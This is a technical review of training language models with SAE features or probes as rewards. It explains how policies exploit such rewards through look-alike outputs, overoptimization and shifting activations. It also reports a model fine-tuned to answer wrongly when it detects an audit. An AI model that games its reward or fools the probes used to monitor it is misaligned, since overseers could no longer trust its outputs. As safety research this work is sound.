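Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, tried to make preference training interpretable by having it act through SAE features. They froze the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, along with an SAE for each, and trained only a small adapter network. The adapter takes the activations at one layer and outputs how much to raise or lower each feature. The SAE's decoder turns these amounts into a vector, which the model adds to those activations. The adapter learned from pairs of better and worse answers to make the better ones more probable.

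A language model then sorted the features by their existing labels. "Style" covered formatting and punctuation, while "alignment" covered concepts such as honesty, safety and ethics. In the smaller model, the adapter raised style's share of active features from 19% to roughly 50% and lowered alignment's share from 23% to 13%. In the larger model, style rose from 12% to 42% and alignment fell from 19% to 9%. Switching off the style edits also raised the training loss more than switching off the alignment edits. In the smaller model, the loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the style edits, but only to 2.63 without the alignment edits. In the larger model, it rose from 2.46 to 3.21 and 2.67 respectively. The team concludes that the adapter learned to use polished presentation as a substitute for quality.

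This conclusion depends on the labels still applying to what the adapter does. A fixed SAE keeps the feature directions the same, and Ferrao and colleagues argue that this avoids the problem of shifting features. But the labels describe the text on which each feature normally fires, whereas the adapter adds a direction whenever doing so lowers the loss, whatever the text is about. What matters then is how the direction affects the output, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that labels based on activating text often get this wrong. Two of the ten features that the larger model's adapter amplified most are labeled "French instructions/computer terms" and "Medical/health statistics". It seems unlikely that people prefer answers with more of either, so these directions probably had some other effect.

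The labels are even less certain because the edits were so strong. The training had no KL penalty, and the larger model's score on school maths problems fell from 76% to zero, while its win rate in a test of general answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extreme values. A label written from normal activations may not describe a feature at those values. The sorting also agreed imperfectly with human annotators, scoring between 0.45 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

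A second experiment gives the style explanation some support. When the team trained new adapters that could not use the style features, the larger model's win rate recovered to 5.6%, and the smaller model's score on a truthfulness test rose from 56.1 to 60.1. However, blocking any large group of heavily used features might have helped too.

### A before-and-after test of labels

None of these studies scores the same label on the same feature before and after training. A proper test for a rewarded feature would go as follows:

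1. Choose a feature, write its label and fix the threshold above which it counts as firing. Score the label on fresh text from the original policy. If the researcher chose the feature for its high score, part of that score was probably luck, and it would fall on new text even without training.
2. Train one copy of the model with the feature's activation as the reward. Train a control copy for about as long with a different reward, such as a program that checks answers, and keep the KL divergence from the original similar.
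3. Give all three models the same new prompts. Have one judge apply the old label to all the answers, without knowing which model wrote them.
4. Repeat both training runs with several random seeds, because reinforcement learning can turn out differently each time.

Suppose the label scores 0.88 on the original policy, 0.83 on the control and 0.70 on the policy trained on the feature. Ordinary training then accounts for a drop of 0.05, and the feature-based reward for a further 0.13. Without the control, we would attribute the entire 0.18 drop to the reward.

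The test needs far more passages than usual. The standard error of a score of 0.85 on *n* passages is √(0.85 × 0.15/*n*), which is 0.095 for 14 passages and 0.018 for 400. With 400 per model, a difference of about 0.05 between two models would be statistically significant. These standard errors account only for the choice of passages, so the seeds are needed to measure how much the training runs vary.

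To find out where a change comes from, the researcher can read each set of texts in both the original and the trained model:

| | Activations from the original model | Activations from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Text from the original policy | The starting score | Effect of changed activations |
| Text from the trained policy | Effect of changed text | Both effects together |

If the reward comes from a frozen copy, only the left-hand column affects training. The bottom right cell matters to anyone who wants to keep using the feature to monitor the trained model.

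The score doesn't show how often the feature fires, because a balanced sample contains equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages even if the reward makes the feature fire on 95% of answers. The researcher should therefore also report how often the feature fires on the policy's answers, and how often the concept is present when it does.

Two additions would make a drop in a label's score easier to interpret. One is to write a new label from the trained policy's text. If the new label scores 0.90 and the old one scores 0.70, the feature probably responds to something different now. If both score poorly, the feature has become harder to describe. The other is to run the same test on random encoder directions, which Korznikov and colleagues found also get fairly good labels. If those labels deteriorate just as much, the drop is not specific to the rewarded feature.

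No published study appears to have run this test after a feature-based reward. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) instead trained small models on human or simulated preferences, then trained new SAEs on the resulting models and had GPT-4 describe the new features. This method can reveal what a trained model represents, but not whether any earlier label still holds.

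The closest recent work is *SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses a frozen SAE in reinforcement learning on maths and code. A program checks each final answer, and standard methods then give every token in an answer the same credit. SAEPO instead compares each token's features with those in other answers to the same question, and gives more credit to tokens that resemble the correct answers more than the incorrect ones. It raised average accuracy over the matched baselines by up to 6.63% on maths and 5.57% on code. The features were useful for training, but better accuracy doesn't show whether their labels still fit. SAEPO also compares whole patterns of features and keeps the program's check as the main reward, so the policy has much less reason to activate any one feature falsely than if it were rewarded for activating that feature.

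## Why rewarding an activation can separate it from its label

If a developer measures the rewarded feature in a frozen copy of the original model, the policy can raise its reward only by changing how often it produces different outputs, but this change alone can make the feature's label wrong.

### A worked example

We can sort the policy's outputs into three kinds. Concept outputs have the property named in the label, and the feature fires on 90% of them. Look-alikes lack the property but share whatever the feature responds to, and it fires on 95% of them. If the label is "the answer is correct", the look-alikes might be confident wrong answers. The third kind is all other outputs, and the feature fires on 1% of them.

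| Kind of output | Share before training | Firings per 1,000 outputs | Share after training | Firings per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 20% | 180 | 10% | 90 |
| Look-alike | 1% | 9.5 | 85% | 807.5 |
| Other | 79% | 7.9 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Total | 100% | 197.4 | 100% | 898 |

Before training, the feature fires on about 20% of outputs, and the labeled concept is present in 91% of those. After training, it fires on about 90% of outputs, but the concept is present in only 10% of those. The concept has become half as common even though the reward has more than quadrupled.

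The feature's recall is still 0.90, but on the policy's own outputs it now fires as often without the concept as with it. Its AUROC on those outputs, counting only whether the feature fires, therefore falls from 0.94 to 0.50.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Developers usually add a KL penalty to prevent this kind of shift. For a given prompt, let *q*(*y*) be the original model's probability of output *y*, *p*(*y*) the policy's probability, and *a*(*y*) the activation. Training tries to maximise the average activation minus the penalty:

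Σ *p*(*y*) *a*(*y*) − β Σ *p*(*y*) log[*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)]

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

*p\**(*y*) = *q*(*y*) exp(*a*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes these probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for *a*(*y*) and substituting the result into the first expression gives

β log *Z* − β Σ *p*(*y*) log[*p*(*y*)/*p\**(*y*)]

The policy has no effect on the first term. The sum in the second term is a KL divergence, which is zero when *p* equals *p\** and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore *p\**, which multiplies each output's original probability by exp(*a*/β) and rescales the results.

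*GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, draws out what this means for any two outputs. The ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exp((*a*₁ − *a*₂)/β), so if the reward ranks a worse output above a better one, training shifts the ratio towards the worse one. To see the effect, start from the same shares as before and give every look-alike an activation of 2, every concept output 1, and everything else 0. The best policy then depends on β as follows:

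| β | Concept | Look-alike | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| 1 | 39% | 5% | 56% |
| 1/2 | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| 1/3 | 45% | 46% | 9% |
| 1/4 | 26% | 72% | 2% |
| 1/5 | 12% | 88% | 0.3% |

As the penalty weakens, the concept first becomes more common because concept outputs replace other outputs. It then becomes rarer because look-alikes replace concept outputs.

Under this formula, outputs with the same activation get the same multiplier, so training changes how often each activation occurs but not the mix of outputs at that activation. If the reward were 1 when the feature fires and 0 when it doesn't, the precision in the first example would stay at 91% however weak the penalty. It could drop to 10% only if the look-alikes had stronger activations than the concept outputs, or if training missed the optimum.

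A policy can easily miss the optimum because it doesn't adjust each output separately. It may learn a general habit, such as sounding confident, that makes the feature fire 95% of the time instead of 90%. If training could change only how often the policy produces each of the three kinds of output, even that five-percentage-point gap would make look-alikes 88% of the outputs at β = 0.01.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, computed the best policy for a real language model. The model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. A second language model judged the answers and rewarded agreement with the user. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and the best policy gave it 37.7% of the time. The same calculation would work with a feature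 in place of the judge, as long as the feature gave each output a fixed score.

The experiment also shows why ordinary checks miss rare look-alikes. The team replaced the judge's scores with the true ones on 256 answers sampled from the original model. About 97% of those answers were correct, so the best policy's error rate was still above 33%. With a sampling method that picked wrong answers about half the time, 256 samples reduced the error rate to 2.1%. This suggests checking a feature's label on the outputs that training would make more common, such as those with the strongest activations.

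### Goodhart's law and independent errors

All of this is an instance of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to "collapse once pressure is placed upon" them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

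- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches extreme values, where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: an intervention changes the measure without changing the goal, as when a teacher raises a pupil's grade.
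- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the measure.

We can work out the regressional case exactly for a feature. Suppose the activation is a sum, *a* = *c* + *e*, where *c* depends on the concept and *e* on a confound. Over the original policy's outputs, let *c* and *e* be independent and normally distributed (Gaussian), with variances σ*c*² and σ*e*². The multiplier exp(*a*/β) then splits into exp(*c*/β) × exp(*e*/β), so we can treat each part separately. If *c* starts with mean μ, its new distribution is proportional to

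exp(−(*c* − μ)²/2σ*c*²) × exp(*c*/β)

Completing the square turns this into a constant times

exp(−(*c* − μ − σ*c*²/β)²/2σ*c*²)

This is a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean that is higher by σ*c*²/β. By the same steps, the mean of *e* rises by σ*e*²/β. The concept's share of the total gain is therefore its share of the variance:

σ*c*² / (σ*c*² + σ*e*²)

With variances of 0.8 and 0.2 and a penalty of β = 0.5, the concept part rises by 1.6 and the confound part by 0.4. A weaker penalty increases both gains, but the confound still accounts for a fifth of the total. That fifth is wasted, though training never weakens the concept.

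The relevant variances are those among different answers to the same prompt, because training can change the policy's answers but not its prompts. A correctness feature may predict correctness well across a whole dataset because it separates easy questions from hard ones. Among answers to one question, most of the feature's variation could still come from how confident the answers sound.

### Over-optimised reward models

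The best measurements of this process come from reward models, separate networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model so that they could measure the true score cheaply. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

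The team used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy stays the same, but the developer generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed these formulas closely:

best-of-*n*: *d*(*A* − *Bd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*A* − *B* log *d*)

*A* and *B* are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. The team chose the first formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the team warns that this result may depend on their settings.

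Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism. For example, longer answers may be better within the ordinary range, so the reward model learns to score them higher, and the policy then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Independent Gaussian errors can't explain the decline, because the true score would keep rising. The table for different values of β shows the same rise and fall. Its look-alikes are rare at first but have the strongest activations.

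Later work found similar patterns elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move given the amount of data behind its reward. In their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, the gain in true reward grew roughly as

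√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, moving further brings no more real improvement. Since log 2 is about 0.7, doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more KL. If anything similar holds for probes, adding labelled examples is a slow way to make one safe to optimise against.

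### Heavy-tailed errors

The Gaussian calculation also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when errors are heavy-tailed, which makes very large ones less rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows.

Consider a policy that copies the original model, except that it produces outputs with an error above *t* with probability 1/*t*. Each of these outputs adds at least *t* to the reward, so the average reward rises by about 1 or more whatever *t* is. The KL divergence depends on how rare such errors were in the original model:

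| *t* | How often the policy produces them | KL if the original chance was 1/*t*³ (heavy tail) | KL if the original chance was exp(−*t*) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the extra reward while barely diverging from the original policy, by making very large errors very rarely. Kwa and colleagues prove that under any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the tail comes from the errors, such a policy may do no better than the original at the real task, because nearly all its outputs are the same. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated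 among the highest values of the measure.

Other penalties weigh rare outputs more heavily. A chi-squared penalty averages the ratio *p*/*q* instead of its logarithm. In the heavy-tailed column, it would be roughly 10, 100 and 1,000, so the penalty for the trick grows with the errors. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) notes that chi-squared penalties provide guarantees that KL penalties can't. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a Rényi penalty, a generalisation of KL, for the same reason.

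The two reward models Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They therefore suspect the decline Gao and colleagues found comes from errors that depend on the true score. Look-alikes are an example, since their large errors occur only where the concept is absent.

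No published study appears to measure whether SAE activations have heavy tails across a policy's outputs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives its artificial features Gaussian strengths cut off at zero, but this is a design choice, not a finding. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) mentions that a feature's activations often cluster around several values, which a single Gaussian would describe badly. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) projected activations onto random directions and found heavier tails than a Gaussian's in some layers. Such tails can still be light by Kwa and colleagues' definition.

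Massive activations are a more specific worry. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) describes a few tokens whose activations are ten to a hundred times larger than any other token's. According to *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025), these activations occur only at specific positions or on specific tokens, such as punctuation marks. If a feature's direction overlaps with them, a few tokens could account for most of the feature's measured activation, and the policy might learn to write those tokens.

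A developer can rule out extreme rewards by capping the activation or by using a probe's output probability, which is always between 0 and 1. Neither method removes look-alikes, which still occur in the first worked example even though the reward there never exceeds 1.

### When training changes the activations themselves

If the developer reads the feature in the policy instead of a frozen copy, training can also change the activation of a given text. The gradient, which shows how the average reward responds to small changes in the policy's weights, then has two parts:

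∇ Σ *p*(*y*) *a*(*y*) = Σ *a*(*y*) ∇*p*(*y*) + Σ *p*(*y*) ∇*a*(*y*)

The first part makes high-scoring outputs more probable, and the second raises the activations on outputs the policy already produces. Standard reinforcement learning uses only the first part and treats the activation as an external score, so any change in what the direction represents is a side effect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes* also uses the second part.

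The simplest way to raise every reading is to add a constant to the activations along the feature's direction. Later layers can subtract the constant, so the text can stay the same and the KL penalty can stay at zero. In the worked example, a large enough constant would make the feature fire on every output. Precision would fall from 91% to 20%, the share of outputs that contain the concept. But AUROC computed from the activations would stay the same, because adding a constant doesn't change their order. More complicated changes to the weights can change the order too.

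Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of causal failure "metric manipulation". Prasad and colleagues ruled it out by using a frozen copy, but Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded their copy from the policy every round, so it remained possible in their setup.

### When the label survives

The argument fails when expressing the concept is the easiest way to raise the activation. For example, little text other than French may activate a feature for French text, and a policy that can already write French can activate the feature by doing so.

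How often the best policy produces look-alikes depends on both their activation and their probability under the original policy. Look-alikes outnumber concept outputs only if their activation is higher by more than β log(*R*), where *R* is how many times more common concept outputs were in the original policy. In the worked example, *R* = 20, so the required advantage is 3.0β. If look-alikes had made up one output in a million, it would be 12.2β. A strong KL penalty therefore protects well against look-alikes that the original policy almost never produces.

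This protection is weaker on difficult prompts. On a hard question, the original model may give a correct answer once in 1,000 attempts and a confident wrong answer half the time. Look-alikes are then initially 500 times as common as correct answers, which need an activation advantage of 6.2β to become equally common. The same feature could therefore keep its label on easy questions but lose it on hard ones.

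The argument can also fail when something else penalises the look-alikes. A program that checks the final answer gives confident wrong answers a low score however strongly they activate the feature. When no such program exists, the developer can subtract from the reward a second score that detects the look-alikes. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as replacing the reward *r* with *r* − λ*s*, where *s* might be an SAE feature's activation or a probe's reading for the unwanted concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. In the example where look-alikes have an activation of 2, subtracting 1.5 from their reward would raise the concept's share at β = 1/5 from 12% to 97%.

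Bhalla and colleagues tested such corrections by changing the example answers for 5% of the training prompts to teach Llama-3.1-8B unwanted traits, including overconfidence. Subtracting a score for the trait during preference training substantially reduced how often the model showed it. But the subtracted score can go wrong in the same way as the original reward. If an overconfidence feature misses some confident wrong answers, those answers keep their full reward, and training can make them more common.

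## Inputs built to activate a feature

Without training a policy, researchers can test whether optimisation can separate a feature from its label. They keep a model's weights fixed and search for inputs that activate the feature. As with a frozen copy, only the input can change, so they check whether the search finds inputs that activate the feature but don't fit its label.

### Pictures of what a unit detects

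The method comes from image recognition. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes how to start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image so that a chosen unit of a network activates more strongly. The aim is to separate what causes the activation from what only accompanies it in photographs. One unit's generated image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, but a more varied set of generated images suggested that the unit detects fur texture. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

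Without constraints, the method mostly produces noise that activates the unit but in which people can't recognise anything. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour natural-looking images. According to *Feature Visualization*, weak constraints produce images with little connection to how the network is used, while strong ones bring back the misleading correlations found in photographs.

Optimised pictures do give people some information about what activates a feature. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures optimised for part of an image classifier, Inception V1, and asked which of two photographs would also activate it strongly. People chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better, at 92%, when they saw strongly activating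 photographs instead of optimised pictures. The task was fairly easy because one photograph came from the top of the activation range and the other from the bottom.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that an optimised picture can also give a completely wrong idea of what a unit detects. They added a small classifier to Inception V1 that distinguishes photographs from optimised pictures, and used it to switch between two detectors. The resulting unit responds to feathers in photographs, but optimising an image for it produces a donut. Applying this method to the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

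The team also tested an unmodified Inception V1, because ordinary networks don't contain a switch built to deceive. In each layer, they compared the activations from photographs of a class, such as cats, with those from the optimised picture for that class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and two photographs of different classes would score 0. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the optimised pictures scored about 0, meaning they were about as similar to photographs of their class as photographs of other classes were. The score rose only in the last third.

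Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures don't explain how networks process natural images. That seems too strong, since their test covers one method and the last-layer units of one network, and the people in Borowski's experiment did learn something from the pictures. But the test does show that an input can activate a unit by a very different route from natural images. A label based on natural images describes only the natural route, while a reward for the activation is the same by either route.

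Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, even if we know a unit's highest and lowest activations and which inputs produce them, no rule for predicting its other activations from this information can guarantee an error smaller than half the range. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than that. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that most pictures mislead. They recommend using the pictures to explore a network, not to confirm what a unit does. Newer methods such as *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) use statistics of real images to make the pictures easier to recognise, but a recognisable picture can still mislead, as the donut did.

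### Fluent text that activates a feature

Text is harder to optimise than images because a word can't change by a tiny amount. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) developed a search for fluent 12-token texts that strongly activate a chosen part of Pythia-12B. They applied it to neurons and random directions, not to probes or SAE features. They measured fluency by cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens, which is lower for more predictable text. Ordinary 12-token passages averaged 3.7, and they counted anything below 6 as normal text.

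One neuron responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." In the search, it also responded to the misspelling "exmaple", and combinations such as "ie for example" activated it strongly. At a cross-entropy of 4, the optimised texts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the highest from 500 million tokens of real text. The label still mostly fit, since nearly every text with an activation above 5 contained some phrase about examples. However, the neuron appears to add up the effects of several phrases, so a policy could raise the activation by using more of them without giving any more examples. At activations below 5, the neuron responded to many unrelated things.

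The team tested 50 random directions in each of seven layers, comparing how strongly the optimised texts and the best passages from 100 million tokens of real text activated them. With no limit on fluency, the optimised texts produced stronger activations. When the team kept only the more fluent optimised texts, those with a cross-entropy below 6, the real passages did slightly better. Much of the search's advantage therefore came from text that people would be unlikely to write.

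SAE features gave a different result. In *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), the same search found texts that activated 95% of the features tested more strongly than the best examples from a training corpus, even when only fluent texts counted. The team chose 205 features of Gemma and Llama models by hand. They counted texts with a cross-entropy of up to 9 as fluent, which may explain part of the difference, although they say this range matches human writing.

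Some of the optimised texts revealed that a feature's label had been wrong from the start. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o each feature's published label and strongest examples, and asked it to write text that would activate the feature. One label misled GPT-4o completely, because the feature mostly fires on the number "1". Another feature seemed to respond to recent celebrities, but the search found that text about famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

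The team also fine-tuned a model to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. When they optimised prompts to make wrong answers more likely, they never found the kind of prompt that triggers this behaviour. They then trained a probe to recognise such prompts and optimised for its direction instead. The new prompts were much closer to the real triggers, and the model answered wrongly in nearly 100% of cases. Optimising for the probe's direction therefore produced something close to what the probe was meant to detect. But the fine-tuning had given the model a distinctive response to audits, which may have made the probe unusually hard to activate with other kinds of prompt.

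### Detecting words or detecting the concept

A strong activation is less worrying if the text still shows what the label describes. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) asked three people to rate optimised texts for 60 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched real examples). Texts from a search with no fluency penalty were usually gibberish, but those with higher activations tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.645). Most texts with higher activations than the strongest real example had a recognisable pattern. Adding a fluency penalty didn't noticeably improve the ratings. One rater was also an author of the study, and all three saw a description of the pattern before judging, which probably made it easier to find.

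Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found that many features that seem to detect reasoning also fire on text that contains none. They selected features by comparing reasoning text with other text, then inserted a few of the words associated with each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features fired. For the remaining features, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated them. It also paraphrased real reasoning so that they stopped firing.

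These results are compatible if many features respond mainly to wording. One feature in Cardoso and colleagues' study fires on words like "bit" and "little", so text that activates it will usually contain them, and a label that mentions those words will stay accurate. A label like "reasoning" describes what the text does, and text can contain all the usual words without doing any reasoning. Similarly, a feature labeled "the answer is correct" may respond only to the usual wording of careful solutions, whether or not the answer is correct.

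### Changing a feature with a single token

The searches so far were designed to maximize an activation. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested how much replacing or adding a single token could change an SAE's feature activations. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with four collections of short texts, including news headlines and film reviews. For each combination of model, SAE and collection, they tested 200 pairs of unrelated texts. They added "The previous sentence is about" after each text and recorded the features at the end, where the model should be representing the topic.

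They tried four kinds of change:

1. Make the whole set of active features as different as possible from the original set.
2. Make the whole set resemble the set for a chosen unrelated text.
3. Switch one feature on or off, with no other text as a target.
4. Switch one feature to the state it has on the unrelated text.

For whole sets of features, the measure was overlap, the share of the strongest features that two texts have in common. In Gemma 2 9B, the first kind of change reduced the overlap with the original text from 100% to between 20% and 30%. The second kind nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. For example, changing "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August" raised the overlap with a headline about a runner from 27.1% to 61.3%.

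The results for single features are more relevant to a reward. The search could change the state of more than 60% of the selected features, and about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. In a headline about Google shares, replacing "bounce" with "estate" moved a feature from 9,715th place to 9th. The same feature ranked 3rd on a headline about a baseball stadium. The search consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest activations, probably because many of them never fire.

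Ordinary rewording had a smaller effect. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap with the original set fell to between 66% and 73%, but none of the selected individual features switched on or off. Those features had the highest or lowest activations on the original text, so they were the least likely to cross the threshold.

### Whether the model changed or only the reading

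If an SAE's features for a text change, the model's activations must have changed too, though perhaps only slightly. To measure the effect on the model, Li and colleagues trained probes on its activations to detect one broad concept per collection, such as whether a headline is about business. They applied each probe to 600 altered texts. The share of texts on which a probe missed the concept rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and by 1.5 points or less in Gemma 2 9B.

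The team concludes that the changes did not substantially alter the model's internal representations. The probes support only the narrower conclusion that one broad concept per collection remained detectable. Suppose the activations were two numbers, with a probe that reads the first and an SAE feature that fires when the second is above 0.5. A change from (5, 1) to (5, 0) would switch off the feature without affecting the probe, even though half of the activations had changed. The result also doesn't show that probes are harder to fool than SAE features, because the search did not target the probes.

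Some of the instability seems to come from the models. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced single words with synonyms in texts given to five small models. On average across layers, about 11 to 18 of an SAE's 20 strongest features stayed in the top 20, depending on the model. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 5 to 14 did. But in their GPT-2 experiments, single synonyms changed the model's next-token prediction 21% of the time, so a perfectly faithful SAE should have changed some of its readings too.

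Ladner and Althoff then retrained an SAE for GPT-2 to reconstruct activations accurately even on altered inputs, which reduced its guaranteed maximum error by about 90%. They could still guarantee only that 2 or 3 of the top 20 features would stay in the top 20, which they attribute to the model's own fragility. They may be right, but this is a lower limit, and more features could actually stay.

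### From a fixed model to a trained policy

These searches show that look-alikes exist for many SAE features, but not how often a trained policy would write them. That depends partly on the KL penalty, which makes unusual tokens expensive. If the policy always writes a token that the original model would have chosen at that point with probability *q*, this adds log(1/*q*) to the KL divergence. Here is what that means with a penalty strength of β = 0.1:

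| Original probability of the token | Added KL | Extra activation needed to make it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1.38 |

Many of Li and colleagues' changes used tokens that are extremely unlikely in context. One replaced "Depot" with a programming term in a headline about the retailer Office Depot. A policy is more likely to adopt familiar phrases like the ones Ma and colleagues inserted, because they incur a smaller penalty and fit into a normal answer. Any other reward for staying on task further discourages the programming term, but may do little to discourage a familiar phrase in a wrong answer.

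Training also has some advantages over a search. With Thompson and colleagues' settings, one search tests 256 texts in each of 300 rounds, or about 77,000 in total, and the next search starts from scratch. A policy trained for 1,000 updates, with 512 answers per update, gets feedback on 512,000 answers, and a behavior that works on one question can carry over to thousands of others. However, the searches use gradients to find promising tokens, whereas standard reinforcement learning uses only the scores of the answers the policy produces.

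If a search finds fluent text that activates a feature without its usual meaning, that is a good reason not to reward the feature on its own. Finding no such text is much weaker evidence that the feature is safe to reward, because a single search can miss inputs that activate it strongly. When Thompson and colleagues ran their search 60 times on the "example" neuron, the highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. The search should also keep the question fixed and change only the answer, as a policy would, because whether an answer is correct depends on the question. Most of these experiments instead optimised standalone text or prompts.

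## A correctness probe used as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy's arithmetic study, a Stanford course project from June 2026, is the fullest account of training a policy with a feature's reading as the only reward. They used the reading of a probe rather than that of an SAE feature, and their policy had only half a billion parameters.

### The puzzle and the probe

A Countdown puzzle gives three or four small numbers and a target. The model must write an equation that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. For 97, 11 and 46 with a target of 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. A simple checker program gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 if it finds no readable equation.

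Yeung and Ramaswamy started with a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that another researcher had fine-tuned on worked solutions. They trained it for 100 updates with the checker's score as the reward, which raised its accuracy on new puzzles from 29% to 55%. The probe is a logistic regression on the resulting model's layer 16 activations at the marker that ends its reasoning, just before it writes its equation.

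On 406 puzzles that the checker-based training had not used, the probe's AUROC was about 0.98. Within a single puzzle, its AUROC averaged 0.927, so it usually scored right attempts higher than wrong attempts at the same puzzle and wasn't just separating easy puzzles from hard ones.

### Choosing among sixteen answers

The probe worked well for choosing between finished answers. The checker-trained model got 54.9% of puzzles right with one attempt. When it made 16 attempts per puzzle and the team kept the one with the highest reading, accuracy rose by 12.1 points to 67.0%. Stopping at the first attempt with a reading above 0.95 gave about the same accuracy with an average of 6.3 attempts. On the half of the puzzles with the highest readings, the model got 98% right. With a model three times as large, choosing among 16 attempts raised accuracy by 8.6 points.

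A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar probe to Qwen2.5-3B on harder maths problems and got an AUROC of about 0.95. When the probe picked from 12 answers per problem, its choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. On a 7B model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice.

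The likely reason is that their probe mostly distinguished between problems, rather than between right and wrong answers to the same problem. On 18 problems that the 3B model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, the average readings for right and wrong answers differed by only 0.55 standard deviations. If the readings are roughly normal, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 within a problem, far below the 0.927 for Countdown. *HSRM* (2026) describes a scorer built to choose between answers to the same problem, which trains on several candidate solutions to each problem and learns to rank the correct ones above the incorrect ones.

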